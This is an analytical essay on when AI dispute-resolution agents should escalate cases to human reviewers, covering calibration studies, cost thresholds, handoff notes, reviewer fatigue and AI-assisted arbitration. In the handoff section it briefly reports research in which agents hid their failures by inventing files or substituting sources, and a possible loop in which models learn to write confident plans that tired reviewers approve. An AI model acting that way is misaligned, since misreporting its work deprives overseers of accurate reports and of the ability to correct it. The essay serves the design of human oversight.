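In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four families, on five sets of recorded human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a person would prefer, and whom a person would say a self-driving car should save in a moral dilemma. The researchers treated the dilemmas as a side test and left them out of the main results. OpenAI's content filters kept one of its two models out of the film test and both out of the dilemmas.

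Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the case and made a prediction, with a sentence of reasoning. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate the case to a human. The first turn usually included a signal about accuracy, such as the fact that lenders had approved 91 per cent of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers varied this figure to see how a model's escalation rate changed with its chance of being right.

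They then fitted a straight line to the results to find each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. A higher threshold means more escalation, though the paper's introduction states the reverse. They hadn't given the models the cost of an error or a review, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But each one implies a ratio between the two costs, shown in the last column.

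| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100 per cent means that the fitted line stays above one half even at perfect accuracy. If a review costs $15, GPT-5-mini acts as if a mistake cost about $32, and Llama 4 Maverick acts as if it cost about $188. A marketplace that switched from one to the other, perhaps to save money, would drastically change its escalation policy without anyone deciding to. Model size doesn't reliably predict how often a model escalates, since the larger Qwen model escalates more than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalates less than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

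To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal and looked up which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 per cent). This indirect method assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's estimate of its own accuracy, but a model might also escalate more because it has less information.

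GPT-5-mini appeared well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80 per cent and an actual accuracy of 78, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments. A marketplace using that agent would pay for needless reviews in one category and let mistakes through in another, so it should check calibration separately for each kind of claim.

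The researchers next told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which is the $60 and $15 of the example and gives the same 75 per cent threshold. They scored how often each model made the choice that the rule recommends:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

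Qwen needed both changes to improve much. GPT-5-mini improved with either one, possibly because OpenAI doesn't let users turn its reasoning off entirely. The figures for runs with extra reasoning come from small samples of 50 cases per condition, instead of 250.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the smaller Qwen model on worked answers that showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of a review. With the standard wording, the model then made the right choice 100 per cent of the time, even on the film data, which was not used in training.

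Without the signal, the model's score fell to about 84 per cent on the two datasets tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. This did little harm where the costs were so lopsided that any plausible accuracy gave the same answer. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the answer depends on the accuracy, the score was only 48 to 68 per cent. The training had taught the model to apply the rule, but it still couldn't tell how likely it was to be right.

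The main limit on applying the result to disputes is that Ruth's file doesn't show how often the agent gets such claims right. The marketplace would have to work out that figure, say 70 per cent, from its own audits. The experiment also assumed fixed, known costs and two possible answers, whereas an agent can refund Ruth $40 and be partly right. For loans, the experiment counted an answer as right if it matched what the lender had done, which might have been unfair.

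### Newer models

The models in that experiment are already old, but more recent tests also find overconfidence, often a lot of it.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and asked them afterwards how likely each solution was to work. The models were 5.5 times as likely to be confident about a failure as to doubt a success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success on command-line tasks before they started. The models gave lower estimates on the harder of two sets of tasks, but their success rates fell by more than their estimates did.

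Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving. Of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, it solved 9.

| Model | Task | Average stated chance | Actual success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Programming | 73% | 35% | 38 |
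| Gemini 3 Pro | Programming | 77% | 22% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming | 61% | 27% | 34 |
| GLM-5.2 | Command line | – | – | 13–15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command line | – | – | 38–41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% | 51 |

These gaps probably overstate the problem for a refund agent. An agent that decides 90 per cent of claims correctly can't overstate its average accuracy by more than ten points, but on hard tasks an agent can overstate it by much more. Selection also widens the gap for the conjectures, because the model picked the problems where it estimated the highest chance of success, and those will include many where its estimate was too high.

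Still, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates contained useful information. A problem it solved had a 71 per cent chance of having a higher estimate than one it failed to solve, compared with 50 per cent if the estimates had been random. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 per cent or above (24 per cent) and 5 of the other 70 (7 per cent). An operator who took the estimates literally would have trusted the model with far too much, but one with a fixed number of reviews could have used them to decide which answers to check first.

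In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), several models became less overconfident and made better choices about which tasks to attempt after seeing their earlier successes and failures. None became fully calibrated, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

In some cases, such as that of the women's jacket, none of the available options is right. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models on legal questions where every listed ruling was wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked one 38 per cent of the time, GPT-6 Luna 67 per cent and Claude Haiku 5.5 81 per cent. When a correct ruling was listed, each model abstained at most 4 per cent of the time. A marketplace could accept more needless reviews to avoid some of the wrong picks. If an error costs $60 and a review costs $15, preventing an error saves $45 after paying for its review, so the marketplace should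 accept up to three needless reviews for each error it prevents.

### Keeping the threshold outside the model

An operator could write the threshold into the agent's instructions and leave the comparison to the model. The evidence is mostly against this.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining scored zero. The best policy is to answer only when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 75 per cent for λ = 3 and 99 per cent for λ = 100. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, even very hard questions on which they reported doubts.

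GPT-5-mini was among them, although it had responded to stated costs in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment. The most likely explanation is that their prompts supplied the accuracy, while here the model had to base its decision on its own uncertainty. Their prompting test also used only one cost ratio, so it doesn't show that the model's threshold would change with the costs.

Moon found that the wording of an instruction can matter more than the number in it. In twelve versions of small open models, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed abstention by less than one point, and in the wrong direction. An operator who added such a line and saw escalations rise sharply might wrongly conclude that the agent was following the threshold.

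Larger models seem to do better, though not well. According to Moon, four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent they still scored worse than if they had never answered. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that confidence predicted abstention in all four models it tested. So models use their confidence when they decide whether to answer, but they don't reliably compare it with the operator's threshold.

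Ordinary software can compare a model's stated confidence with the threshold. When Wang and colleagues did this themselves instead of leaving it to the models, every model scored better at the high penalties. GPT-5-mini's score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09, where abstaining scores zero. But all ten models still scored below zero on the hardest questions because they were still overconfident.

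The marketplace therefore also has to correct the agent's stated confidence before comparing it with the threshold. Suppose it audits 200 claims on which the agent stated 90 per cent confidence and finds that the agent was right on 140. The software should then treat a stated 90 per cent as 70 per cent. The next such claim escalates if reviewers are perfect, since the threshold is then 75 per cent, but not if they err a tenth of the time, which lowers the threshold to 65 per cent.

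Moon's experiments suggest how much data this takes. For one model at the 75 per cent threshold, a correction based on 100 labelled questions did worse than never answering, while one based on 200 did slightly better. The labelled cases also have to resemble the new ones. A correction fitted to one set of trivia questions failed on another set about more obscure subjects, where the system answered far too many questions. A marketplace that calibrated its agent on kitchen appliances should audit again before using it for concert tickets.

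### Escalating partway through

So far, the agent has decided whether to escalate only once, with all the information in hand. In practice, it can ask a question, look something up or wait for evidence, and its chance of being right changes as it does so. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the choice as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent must decide when to stop gathering information and act. The paper covers routing, where a small model hands its task to a larger one, rather than escalation to a person, but the same mathematics applies to both.

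Shaikh first compares escalating now with finishing the task alone. The agent should escalate if its chance of success is below

*q* − γ/*L* + (remaining steps × cost per step)/*L*,

where *q* is the accuracy of whoever takes over, γ the cost of the transfer and *L* the cost of an error. When no steps remain, this is the earlier rule for fallible reviewers, and with *q* = 90 per cent, γ = $15 and *L* = $60 it gives the same 65 per cent. Remaining work raises the threshold, because escalating early saves the cost of doing it.

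That comparison leaves out a third possibility, which is to carry on a little longer and then decide. Suppose the agent has a 60 per cent chance of deciding Ruth's claim correctly. Escalating now costs $21, including the employee's mistakes. Waiting for Ruth's film of the empty grinder costs $1. Half the time the film will raise the agent's chance to 95 per cent, and it can decide at an expected cost of $3. Otherwise its chance drops to 25 per cent and it escalates for $21. The average cost is

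$1 + ½ × $3 + ½ × $21 = $13,

so the agent should wait, even though 60 per cent is below the threshold. On average the film leaves its confidence where it was. Waiting pays because the agent can act differently depending on what the film shows.

The best threshold can therefore be much lower early in a task than at the end. In Shaikh's simulation, it stayed between 2 and 8 per cent until the last step, then jumped to 75 per cent. However, Shaikh retracts an earlier draft's claim that the threshold always rises, because the agent should escalate at once if each further step is expensive enough.

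The original version had only simulations. The revision of August 2026 adds one experiment with real models. A small coding model worked on 257 programming tasks, and the system could hand a task over to a larger model. It handed over 37 per cent of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through. Accuracy rose from 62 to 75 per cent for about the same amount of computing, because abandoning hopeless attempts saved as much as the larger model used. The experiment used one pair of models and a constant threshold, so it supports handing over early but doesn't test the optimal-stopping rule.

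It also shows why *q* should be estimated from the escalated cases. The larger model solved 81 per cent of all the tasks but only 56 per cent (54 of 97) of those the smaller model failed. Employees may well show a similar drop, because ambiguous damage to a grinder is hard for anyone to assess.

*The Handoff Tax* (2026) compared early, middle and late transfers between a cheap model and an expensive one. Late transfers saved the most money and mostly preserved quality. In a writing task, quality fell from 49 to 46 points, probably because the expensive model started from a draft that the cheap one had mostly finished. In a dispute, a late transfer also keeps Ruth and Karel waiting, a drawback that didn't apply in either paper.

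### What waiting costs

The Civil Resolution Tribunal took 150 days on average to resolve a dispute in 2022/23, 208 the next year and 277 the year after. The median rose from 123 to 217 days. Over the same period, the share of survey respondents who thought the tribunal had handled their dispute in a timely manner fell from 67 to 51 per cent. Few people answer the survey, but the decline fits the longer resolution times.

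The average time nearly doubled even though final decisions fell from 26 per cent of closed disputes to 23 per cent, so a rising escalation rate didn't cause the delay. The tribunal blames more claims and too few staff, and its figures support this. New claims were 66 per cent higher in 2024/25 than three years earlier, and by the end of that year the tribunal had a backlog of about 14 months' work at its current pace. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) for August still mentions a high volume of claims. A threshold that sends staff a manageable number of cases when the operator sets it can lead to long queues later, even if the share of cases that escalate stays the same.

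The cost of a day's wait is harder to estimate. The best-known evidence comes from eBay. In *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*, Rule describes how his team separated several hundred thousand buyers who were active in a particular month into those who filed a dispute that month and those who didn't. For each buyer, they divided spending in the three months afterwards by spending in the three months before.

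The ratio was about 108 per cent for buyers who hadn't filed a dispute and 114 per cent for those who had. It was highest, at 117 per cent, for buyers who reached an agreement with the seller. Even buyers who lost increased their spending more than those who had never filed. The exception was buyers whose dispute lasted more than six weeks, who made up less than 1 per cent of the accounts. Rule concludes that buyers would rather lose quickly than wait.

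The study can't establish that. The buyers sorted themselves into groups, whereas a company running an A/B test assigns people at random, so Rule's description of the study as a "backward-looking A/B test" is wrong. Someone who has just begun to shop more on eBay is more likely both to have a dispute and to spend more afterwards. Slow disputes were probably also more serious, with higher stakes or a seller who had vanished, and those buyers might have spent less no matter how quickly eBay ruled. The slow disputes also continued into the three months in which the team measured later spending, so the drop may have been temporary.

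Rule's wording is also inconsistent. In one place he writes that the slow group "decreased their activity" and in another that its ratio fell below that of buyers who never filed. A ratio of 104 per cent would fit the second description and still mean that the slow group spent more than before.

The finding suggests being careful with waits of more than a few weeks, at least for small purchases. It gives no basis for putting a price on each day of delay, but it does suggest that the harm from waiting may not rise steadily. If buyers hardly mind two weeks but leave after six, the marketplace should worry less about the average wait than about the claims that wait longest. It could promise a decision within, say, four weeks and hire enough people to keep that promise.

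### Errors without a price

Every version of the rule needs a figure for the harm an error causes. A wrong refund costs Ruth $80, but there seems to be no such figure for the harm to someone when an agent wrongly lets an intimate photograph stay online or closes the account she lives on.

Comparing costs with the money at stake also gives strange results in ordinary cases. The tribunal spent an average of $2,109 on each dispute it closed in 2024/25. That figure covers everything from intake to decision, not just one review, but it is more than many small claims are worth. If the tribunal weighed that cost only against the sum in dispute, a person claiming $1,000 would never get a human decision. British Columbia pays anyway, presumably because it thinks people should be able to get a ruling even when their claim is worth less than it costs to decide.

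Setting a very high price on such errors does not guarantee a human decision to someone who is entitled to one. As the cost of an error grows, the cost of a review becomes negligible by comparison and the threshold approaches *q*, the accuracy of the employee. If she is right 90 per cent of the time and the agent 95, the agent keeps the case even if a mistake costs a billion dollars. The formula accounts only for accuracy and cost, so no number in it can represent an entitlement that holds even when the software is more accurate.

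These cases are better handled by category rules, which apply before anyone calculates a threshold. The tribunal's fast track for intimate images works this way, and it resolved those disputes in 58 days on average in 2024/25, compared with 277 days for all disputes. The software should apply the category rule because the agent might not. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's moral dilemmas, the models escalated between 68 and 100 per cent of the time, so one of them still decided about a third of the life-and-death cases by itself.

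The objection still partly holds, because the reserved cases need the same employees. Intimate-image cases made up only 2 per cent of the disputes the tribunal closed. Accident-benefit cases, which it gives the next priority, took 349 days on average, longer than cases in general. A category rule can guarantee that a person decides, but it can make the decision quick only if few other cases have the same priority.

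The marketplace can at least calculate what it loses by reserving reviews. Suppose it sets aside 40 of its 100 reviews for claims about injuries and closed accounts. The remaining 60 go to the least certain of the 1,000 ordinary claims, and the cut-off falls from 55 to 53 per cent. The agent now decides 40 claims that an employee would have taken, and its additional mistakes cost about $860. That is the cost to ordinary claimants, and roughly what it would be worth spending on 40 more reviews, but it doesn't measure the value of anyone's rights.

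## Handing the case over

The threshold determines only which cases the agent escalates. How well an employee decides those cases depends on the information, time and authority she receives in the handoff.

A complete handoff gives the employee the question she has to decide, the original evidence, an account of what the agent established and what it could not, the reason for the escalation, and the deadline. It also gives her the power to overrule the agent, since without it she would only be approving the agent's decision.

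### Two notes about one grinder

Take the version of Ruth's claim in which the agent may order refunds of up to $100 but the two films conflict. Hers shows the empty grinder stalling, and Karel's shows it running normally, he says on the day before he posted it. The agent sees a 60 per cent chance that Ruth is owed a refund, which is below its threshold, and sends an employee this note with 43 messages attached:

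> Buyer reports defective coffee grinder ($80). Seller disputes. Buyer is frustrated and has contacted us 11 times. Seller offered $40, buyer would take $60. Recommended action: full refund. [Approve] [Return to agent]

The note omits the conflict between the two films, which is the only reason the employee has the case. It presents a 60 per cent chance as a plain recommendation. It also describes Ruth's mood, which has no bearing on the motor. The two buttons leave no way to order a partial refund.

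A better note would look like this:

| Part | What the employee receives |
|---|---|
| Question | Was the grinder faulty when Karel posted it? If the damage happened in transit, who bears the loss? |
| Evidence | The listing, both films and Ruth's photographs of the packaging, all as the parties uploaded them |
| Established | The serial numbers match, and Ruth's hopper is empty |
| Not established | When Karel made his film. The agent asked him for the original file yesterday, and he has until tomorrow to send it |
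| Reason for escalation | The films conflict, and the agent can't tell which to rely on |
| Time left | Four days until the date by which the marketplace promised a decision |
| Powers | Order a full refund, a partial one or none; ask either party for more evidence |

An agent is most likely to get the "not established" line wrong, because there it has to report its own failures. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or substituting other sources. They suggest checking an agent's summary against the raw log of its actions. Ordinary software could also fill in part of the note from the log, including any question that Karel hasn't answered.

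British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal prepares cases in a similar way, with a human case manager in the agent's place. Under its *Standard Rules* (2026), the case manager confirms which claims are going forward, considers whether a statement of agreed facts would help, and directs the exchange of evidence. After that, the tribunal accepts changes to the claim only in extraordinary circumstances, so the question stays the same while the parties argue.

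The parties write the arguments themselves. Each side gets up to 20,000 characters per claim, and the applicant gets another 10,000 to reply, so a tribunal member reads at most about 8,000 words of argument on each claim. A marketplace could give Ruth and Karel 200 words each. Their own accounts would protect them if the agent had misunderstood the dispute, since its summary would repeat the mistake.

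### What hospitals learned about handoffs

The best evidence that a structured handoff prevents mistakes comes from medicine, where doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested a scheme called I-PASS in nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, where the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. The hospitals also trained their junior doctors in the method and observed them using it.

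The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the change. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23 per cent, and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

No hospital kept the old method for comparison, so another change over the same months could explain the improvement. But harm that the doctors couldn't have prevented barely changed, which makes it less likely that the patients had become easier to treat. Three of the nine hospitals showed no significant improvement. The study also can't separate the effect of the headings from that of the training and observation.

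The 23 per cent figure doesn't apply to disputes. Both doctors want the patient to recover, and the incoming one can usually phone the other with questions. An agent may write an equally fluent note whether or not it has understood the case. But fixed headings probably help any reader notice that something is missing, and the repeat-back is worth copying. The employee could write one sentence saying what she thinks she has to decide, and the software could send it to both parties. The buyer who received a women's jacket would then have seen at once that eBay's assistant had wrongly recorded the complaint as a problem of fit.

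### Should the agent pass on its view?

Whether the agent's conclusion helps the employee depends on how often the agent is right and how readily she defers to it. Hiding the conclusion does seem wasteful, since the agent has read the whole file.

Suppose there are only two possible outcomes. When the employee and the agent disagree, she adopts its view a fraction *s* of the time, without being able to tell which of them is right. If her accuracy alone is *q* and the agent's is *p*, her accuracy after seeing its view is

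*q* + *s*(*p* − *q*).

If the human decision-maker is right 80 per cent of the time on cases like this one and the agent is right 60 per cent of the time, deferring to the agent in half of their disagreements lowers her accuracy to 70 per cent. If the agent is right 95 per cent of the time, deferring to it equally often raises her accuracy to 87.5 per cent.

Whether the agent's recommendation helps the employee therefore depends on why the agent escalated. When it escalates because its confidence is below a properly set threshold, *p* is lower than *q*, so its recommendation makes her less accurate unless she can tell good advice from bad. When it escalates only because the refund exceeds its limit, it may well be more accurate than she is, and its recommendation is useful.

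People have trouble telling good advice from bad. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI critically. Since the advice was wrong on only half of the cases, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large.

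The order in which people see the two opinions may matter less. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 clinicians. Accuracy was 85 per cent when the AI gave its diagnosis first and 82 per cent when the clinician did, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75 per cent.

But the AI scored 90 per cent by itself in that trial, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial doesn't show that the order is harmless when the agent is weaker than the reviewer, as it should be in a low-confidence escalation. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people agree with a machine more often if they see its answer before forming their own. They recommend that reviewers record their own view first, but concede that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

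For Ruth's claim, the note should give the agent's findings but not its verdict. The employee can read the verdict after recording her decision, and change her mind if she sees that she missed something. This takes a little longer, but it also gives the marketplace a record of how often she and the agent are each right on the same cases, before the agent's verdict can influence her. The marketplace needs that record anyway to set the threshold.

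A note can be biased even if it leaves out the verdict. If the agent attached Ruth's film but accidentally left out Karel's, the omission would influence the employee more than any recommendation could.

### Offers the decider should not see

The employee also learned from the poor note that Karel had offered $40. Suppose Karel believes the grinder worked but sees a 50 per cent chance of losing. A ruling would cost him $40 on average, so he can sensibly offer that much without admitting fault. If the offer makes the employee think Karel is probably at fault, and raises his chance of losing to 60 per cent, his average loss rises to $48. An offer that Ruth rejects has then cost him $8, and he may offer nothing next time.

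To prevent this, the Civil Resolution Tribunal makes settlement communications confidential. A party may disclose them to the tribunal member only if the parties agree in writing, a court or tribunal requires it, the communications would ordinarily be disclosed in such a proceeding, or the communications are abusive or threaten bodily harm.

The confidentiality rule protects bargaining, but a party can't hide evidence by mentioning it in a negotiation. Under the *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act*, a record that a party would otherwise have to produce stays available even if it was shared during settlement talks. The tribunal member would therefore see Karel's film but not his message offering $40. A message such as "It sometimes stalled for me too, so let's say $40" is a harder case. The rule probably keeps it from the member, which hides something true. But the parties must disclose all relevant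 evidence, even if it hurts their case, and knowingly giving the tribunal false information is an offence.

Under the Act, a case manager may tell the parties how the tribunal would probably rule, but normally neither the case manager nor the parties may pass that assessment on. If the parties consent, the case manager can send the tribunal a recommendation, or even a complete draft decision, which the tribunal must consider but need not follow. The parties can also agree to let a case manager who is a tribunal member decide the claim.

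A case manager in British Columbia can talk privately with one side and ask about its ability to pay, so the manager's opinion may rest on things the other side never had a chance to answer. The same is true of the opinion of an agent that has mediated between Ruth and Karel. Even if the agent deletes the offers from its note, a recommendation of $50 after bids of $40 and $60 reveals them. The marketplace should have a separate run of the model write the note, using a file that excludes the negotiation.

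Withholding the offers prevents the employee from seeing that Karel spent three weeks making offers he never meant to honour. If the marketplace wants to penalise stalling, it can show her the negotiation record after she has decided who was right about the grinder.

### When review becomes a formality

An employee may receive a complete note and still approve the request without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that human oversight of agents is heading this way. Agents produce more material than a person can follow, and most of their requests are harmless, so people who approve without looking seldom face consequences. They also lose practice at the work they are supposed to check. In 1983, Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared to take over from a failing machine as the machine improves.

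They also warn that if a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work and trains the next model on them, the model may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't claim to have measured it.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for letting software make more of these decisions.

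A high approval rate by itself proves little. If 95 per cent of an agent's requests are fine, a perfect reviewer approves 95 per cent of them, and a reviewer who approves without reading approves them all. The two reviewers are hard to tell apart by their approval rates, even though the second catches none of the bad requests.

The argument is also stronger for approvals than for escalation. Mitchell and colleagues draw much of their evidence from people who supervise coding agents and have to follow a stream of actions while doing their own work. Ruth's file, by contrast, is finite and doesn't change while the employee watches the films. If the agent gives her no verdict to accept, she has to reach one herself.

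The reviewer can still lose her skill if the agent settles every ordinary claim and leaves her only the strange ones. She may forget what an honest grinder claim looks like. The problem is worse for new employees, who used to learn on the easy cases. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI. The marketplace could provide it through the random audit of cases that nobody escalated, if reviewers decide those cases before seeing the agent's decisions.

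Sending people fewer and better-chosen cases should help with fatigue, but it doesn't prove that anyone is reading them. Planted test cases can show whether people are. The marketplace takes closed disputes with known answers, changes the names, adds a wrong recommendation or a mismatched serial number, and puts them in the queue. Mitchell and colleagues call such cases canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

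A few canaries measure one person's attention only roughly. If an employee catches 12 out of 20, her estimated detection rate is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 21 points. The marketplace should pool results across its staff before changing anything important. It should also keep individual scores out of pay decisions, because employees would otherwise learn to look for whatever the test cases have in common. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that targets distort it.

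Canaries won't help an employee who notices everything but has no time to act on it. If her manager counts the files she closes each hour, she scores better by accepting the agent's view than by asking Karel for his original film. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and bar people who benefit from an approval from giving it. In the marketplace, the team deciding refunds therefore shouldn't have a refund budget.

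### A human signature on every outcome

Some operators avoid choosing which cases to escalate by having a person sign every decision. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that has run private arbitrations since 1926, does this with its AI Arbitrator. The service began with construction disputes between two parties who had agreed to a decision based only on documents, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It has since expanded to similar commercial cases.

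Both sides must agree to AI-led arbitration under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), and filing a claim costs $2,500. The parties file their arguments and evidence, the AI summarises them, and the parties check and comment on the summaries. The AI drafts an award and selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster, who can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft.

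Letting the parties correct the summaries is the best feature of this procedure, and a marketplace could copy it cheaply. But the arbitrator also reads the AI's analysis of the key issues and its draft award, which the parties never see, according to *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's page about the service. If the AI misreads a contract clause in its analysis, the arbitrator has to catch the mistake alone. After the award, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

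The arbitrator has all the authority that a good handoff requires, but at each step responds to text the AI has already written. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, analyses them for the arbitrator to comment on, and then drafts the award. The rules don't require the arbitrator to form an independent view first. The award is due five business days after the parties' deadline for comments, unless the association grants an extension in exceptional circumstances.

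Under the association's rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, but its page for customers calls the AI an analytical tool that doesn't decide cases on its own. Both descriptions can be true if the arbitrator really reconsiders the draft. If arbitrators sign most drafts unchanged, the rules are more accurate.

The results so far don't show which it is. According to *The AI Arbitrator*, a May 2026 article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, no award had come out by March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent. The American Arbitration Association now cites "early results" showing that construction cases finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less. But the article had already reported almost the same percentages as the association's claims, so they may have started as estimates. The association's page doesn't say how many awards there have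 been or how often arbitrators changed the draft.

Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports a more ambitious forecast by the association, that cases will take 30–45 days instead of 60–75. The rules allow much longer. If the parties use all their time and nobody files a counterclaim or gets an extension, the response, the two main submissions and the reply take 40 business days, and the award can take another five. That is 63 calendar days, before adding the time for comments on the summaries. A case can finish in 45 days only if the parties file early, which depends more on them than on the AI.

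Courts have begun to consider how much an arbitrator may delegate. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party asked an American court to treat an arbitrator's AI-assisted drafting as outsourcing his role. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect such overreliance without an obvious sign such as an invented citation. A dated note of the arbitrator's own view, written before they open the AI draft, would be reasonable evidence of independent judgement. So would a record of their changes to the draft, though a careful arbitrator may find nothing to change.

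Having a human sign everything puts a person in front of the cases that an agent wrongly considers routine, which escalation can't do. One such case is the claim from the buyer who filmed a different grinder. But the person will notice the serial number only if there is time to look. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 claims take 333 hours. That is enough time to spend more than three hours on each of 100 well-chosen claims, or an hour on each of 100 escalated claims and 20 minutes on each of 700 others chosen at random. For disputes large enough to justify a $2,500 fee, a signature on every outcome may be affordable. For $80 refunds, operators would be tempted to cut the time to a minute or so, which would make the signature mean very little.

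### While the case waits

Ruth should hear promptly that the agent has handed over her claim. The notice should state whether a person or another program will decide it, the date by which they will decide, and the possible outcomes. It should also include the agent's summary, let her correct it, and explain that whoever decides the claim won't see the offers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal tells parties when facilitation, the bargaining stage, has ended, and again when it has assigned a tribunal member to decide the case.

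After escalating a case, the agent should usually take no further action until the employee decides. If it keeps sending Ruth offers, or lets an inactivity timer close her claim, it hasn't really handed the case over. But if Karel already has the $80, he gains from every day of delay, so the marketplace should hold the money until the ruling. Holding it does little harm to either of them and is easy to reverse.

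Suspending an account is harder. Suppose the agent sees a 30 per cent chance that a seller is a fraud, and a review takes three days. A suspension would cost an honest seller $600 in lost sales, while a dishonest seller left alone would take $1,000 from buyers. Suspending costs $420 on average (70 per cent of $600), and waiting costs $300 (30 per cent of $1,000). Letting the seller trade but holding the payouts is better than either. If the delay costs an honest seller $50, the average cost is $35, plus any inconvenience to buyers before they get their money back.

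The parties may also want to settle while they wait. The American Arbitration Association lets them pause a case for up to 30 days, or longer, but only if both agree. The Civil Resolution Tribunal can send a dispute back to facilitation on its own initiative and suspend the decision process in the meantime, which helps when late evidence changes both sides' minds. On a marketplace, though, requiring both parties' consent is safer, because otherwise Karel could ask for more talks whenever a ruling was near.

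An escalated case can also end without a ruling. If nobody pays the tribunal's decision fee in time, the tribunal may dismiss the dispute, refuse to resolve it or hear it anyway. A marketplace that charges no fee still has to plan for employees missing their deadlines, which will happen whenever the queue grows. If the employee handling Ruth's claim misses her deadline, the claim should go to another employee, with the money still on hold and a new date for Ruth and Karel. The agent's recommendation should not take effect by default, because it had only a 60 per cent chance of being right, which is why the agent escalated the claim.

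## How the parties game escalation

Ruth and Karel can learn the rules and plan around them, which is often harmless. It becomes gaming when one of them changes their behaviour or the records to put the case on their preferred side of a threshold without changing its merits.

Small claims courts are a good test of that definition because they publish their limits. NCSC (2023), an American research body for state courts, lists limits from $2,500 in Kentucky to $20,000 or more in Delaware, Tennessee and Texas. In California, someone whose claim exceeds the limit can still use small claims court if she gives up the excess, according to *What to Do When a Claim is too Small*, a guide by the law firm Lewitt Hackman. Suppose the limit is $10,000 and a roofer has done $11,500 of damage. The homeowner sues for $10,000 because a lawyer would cost her more than the $1,500 she gives up.

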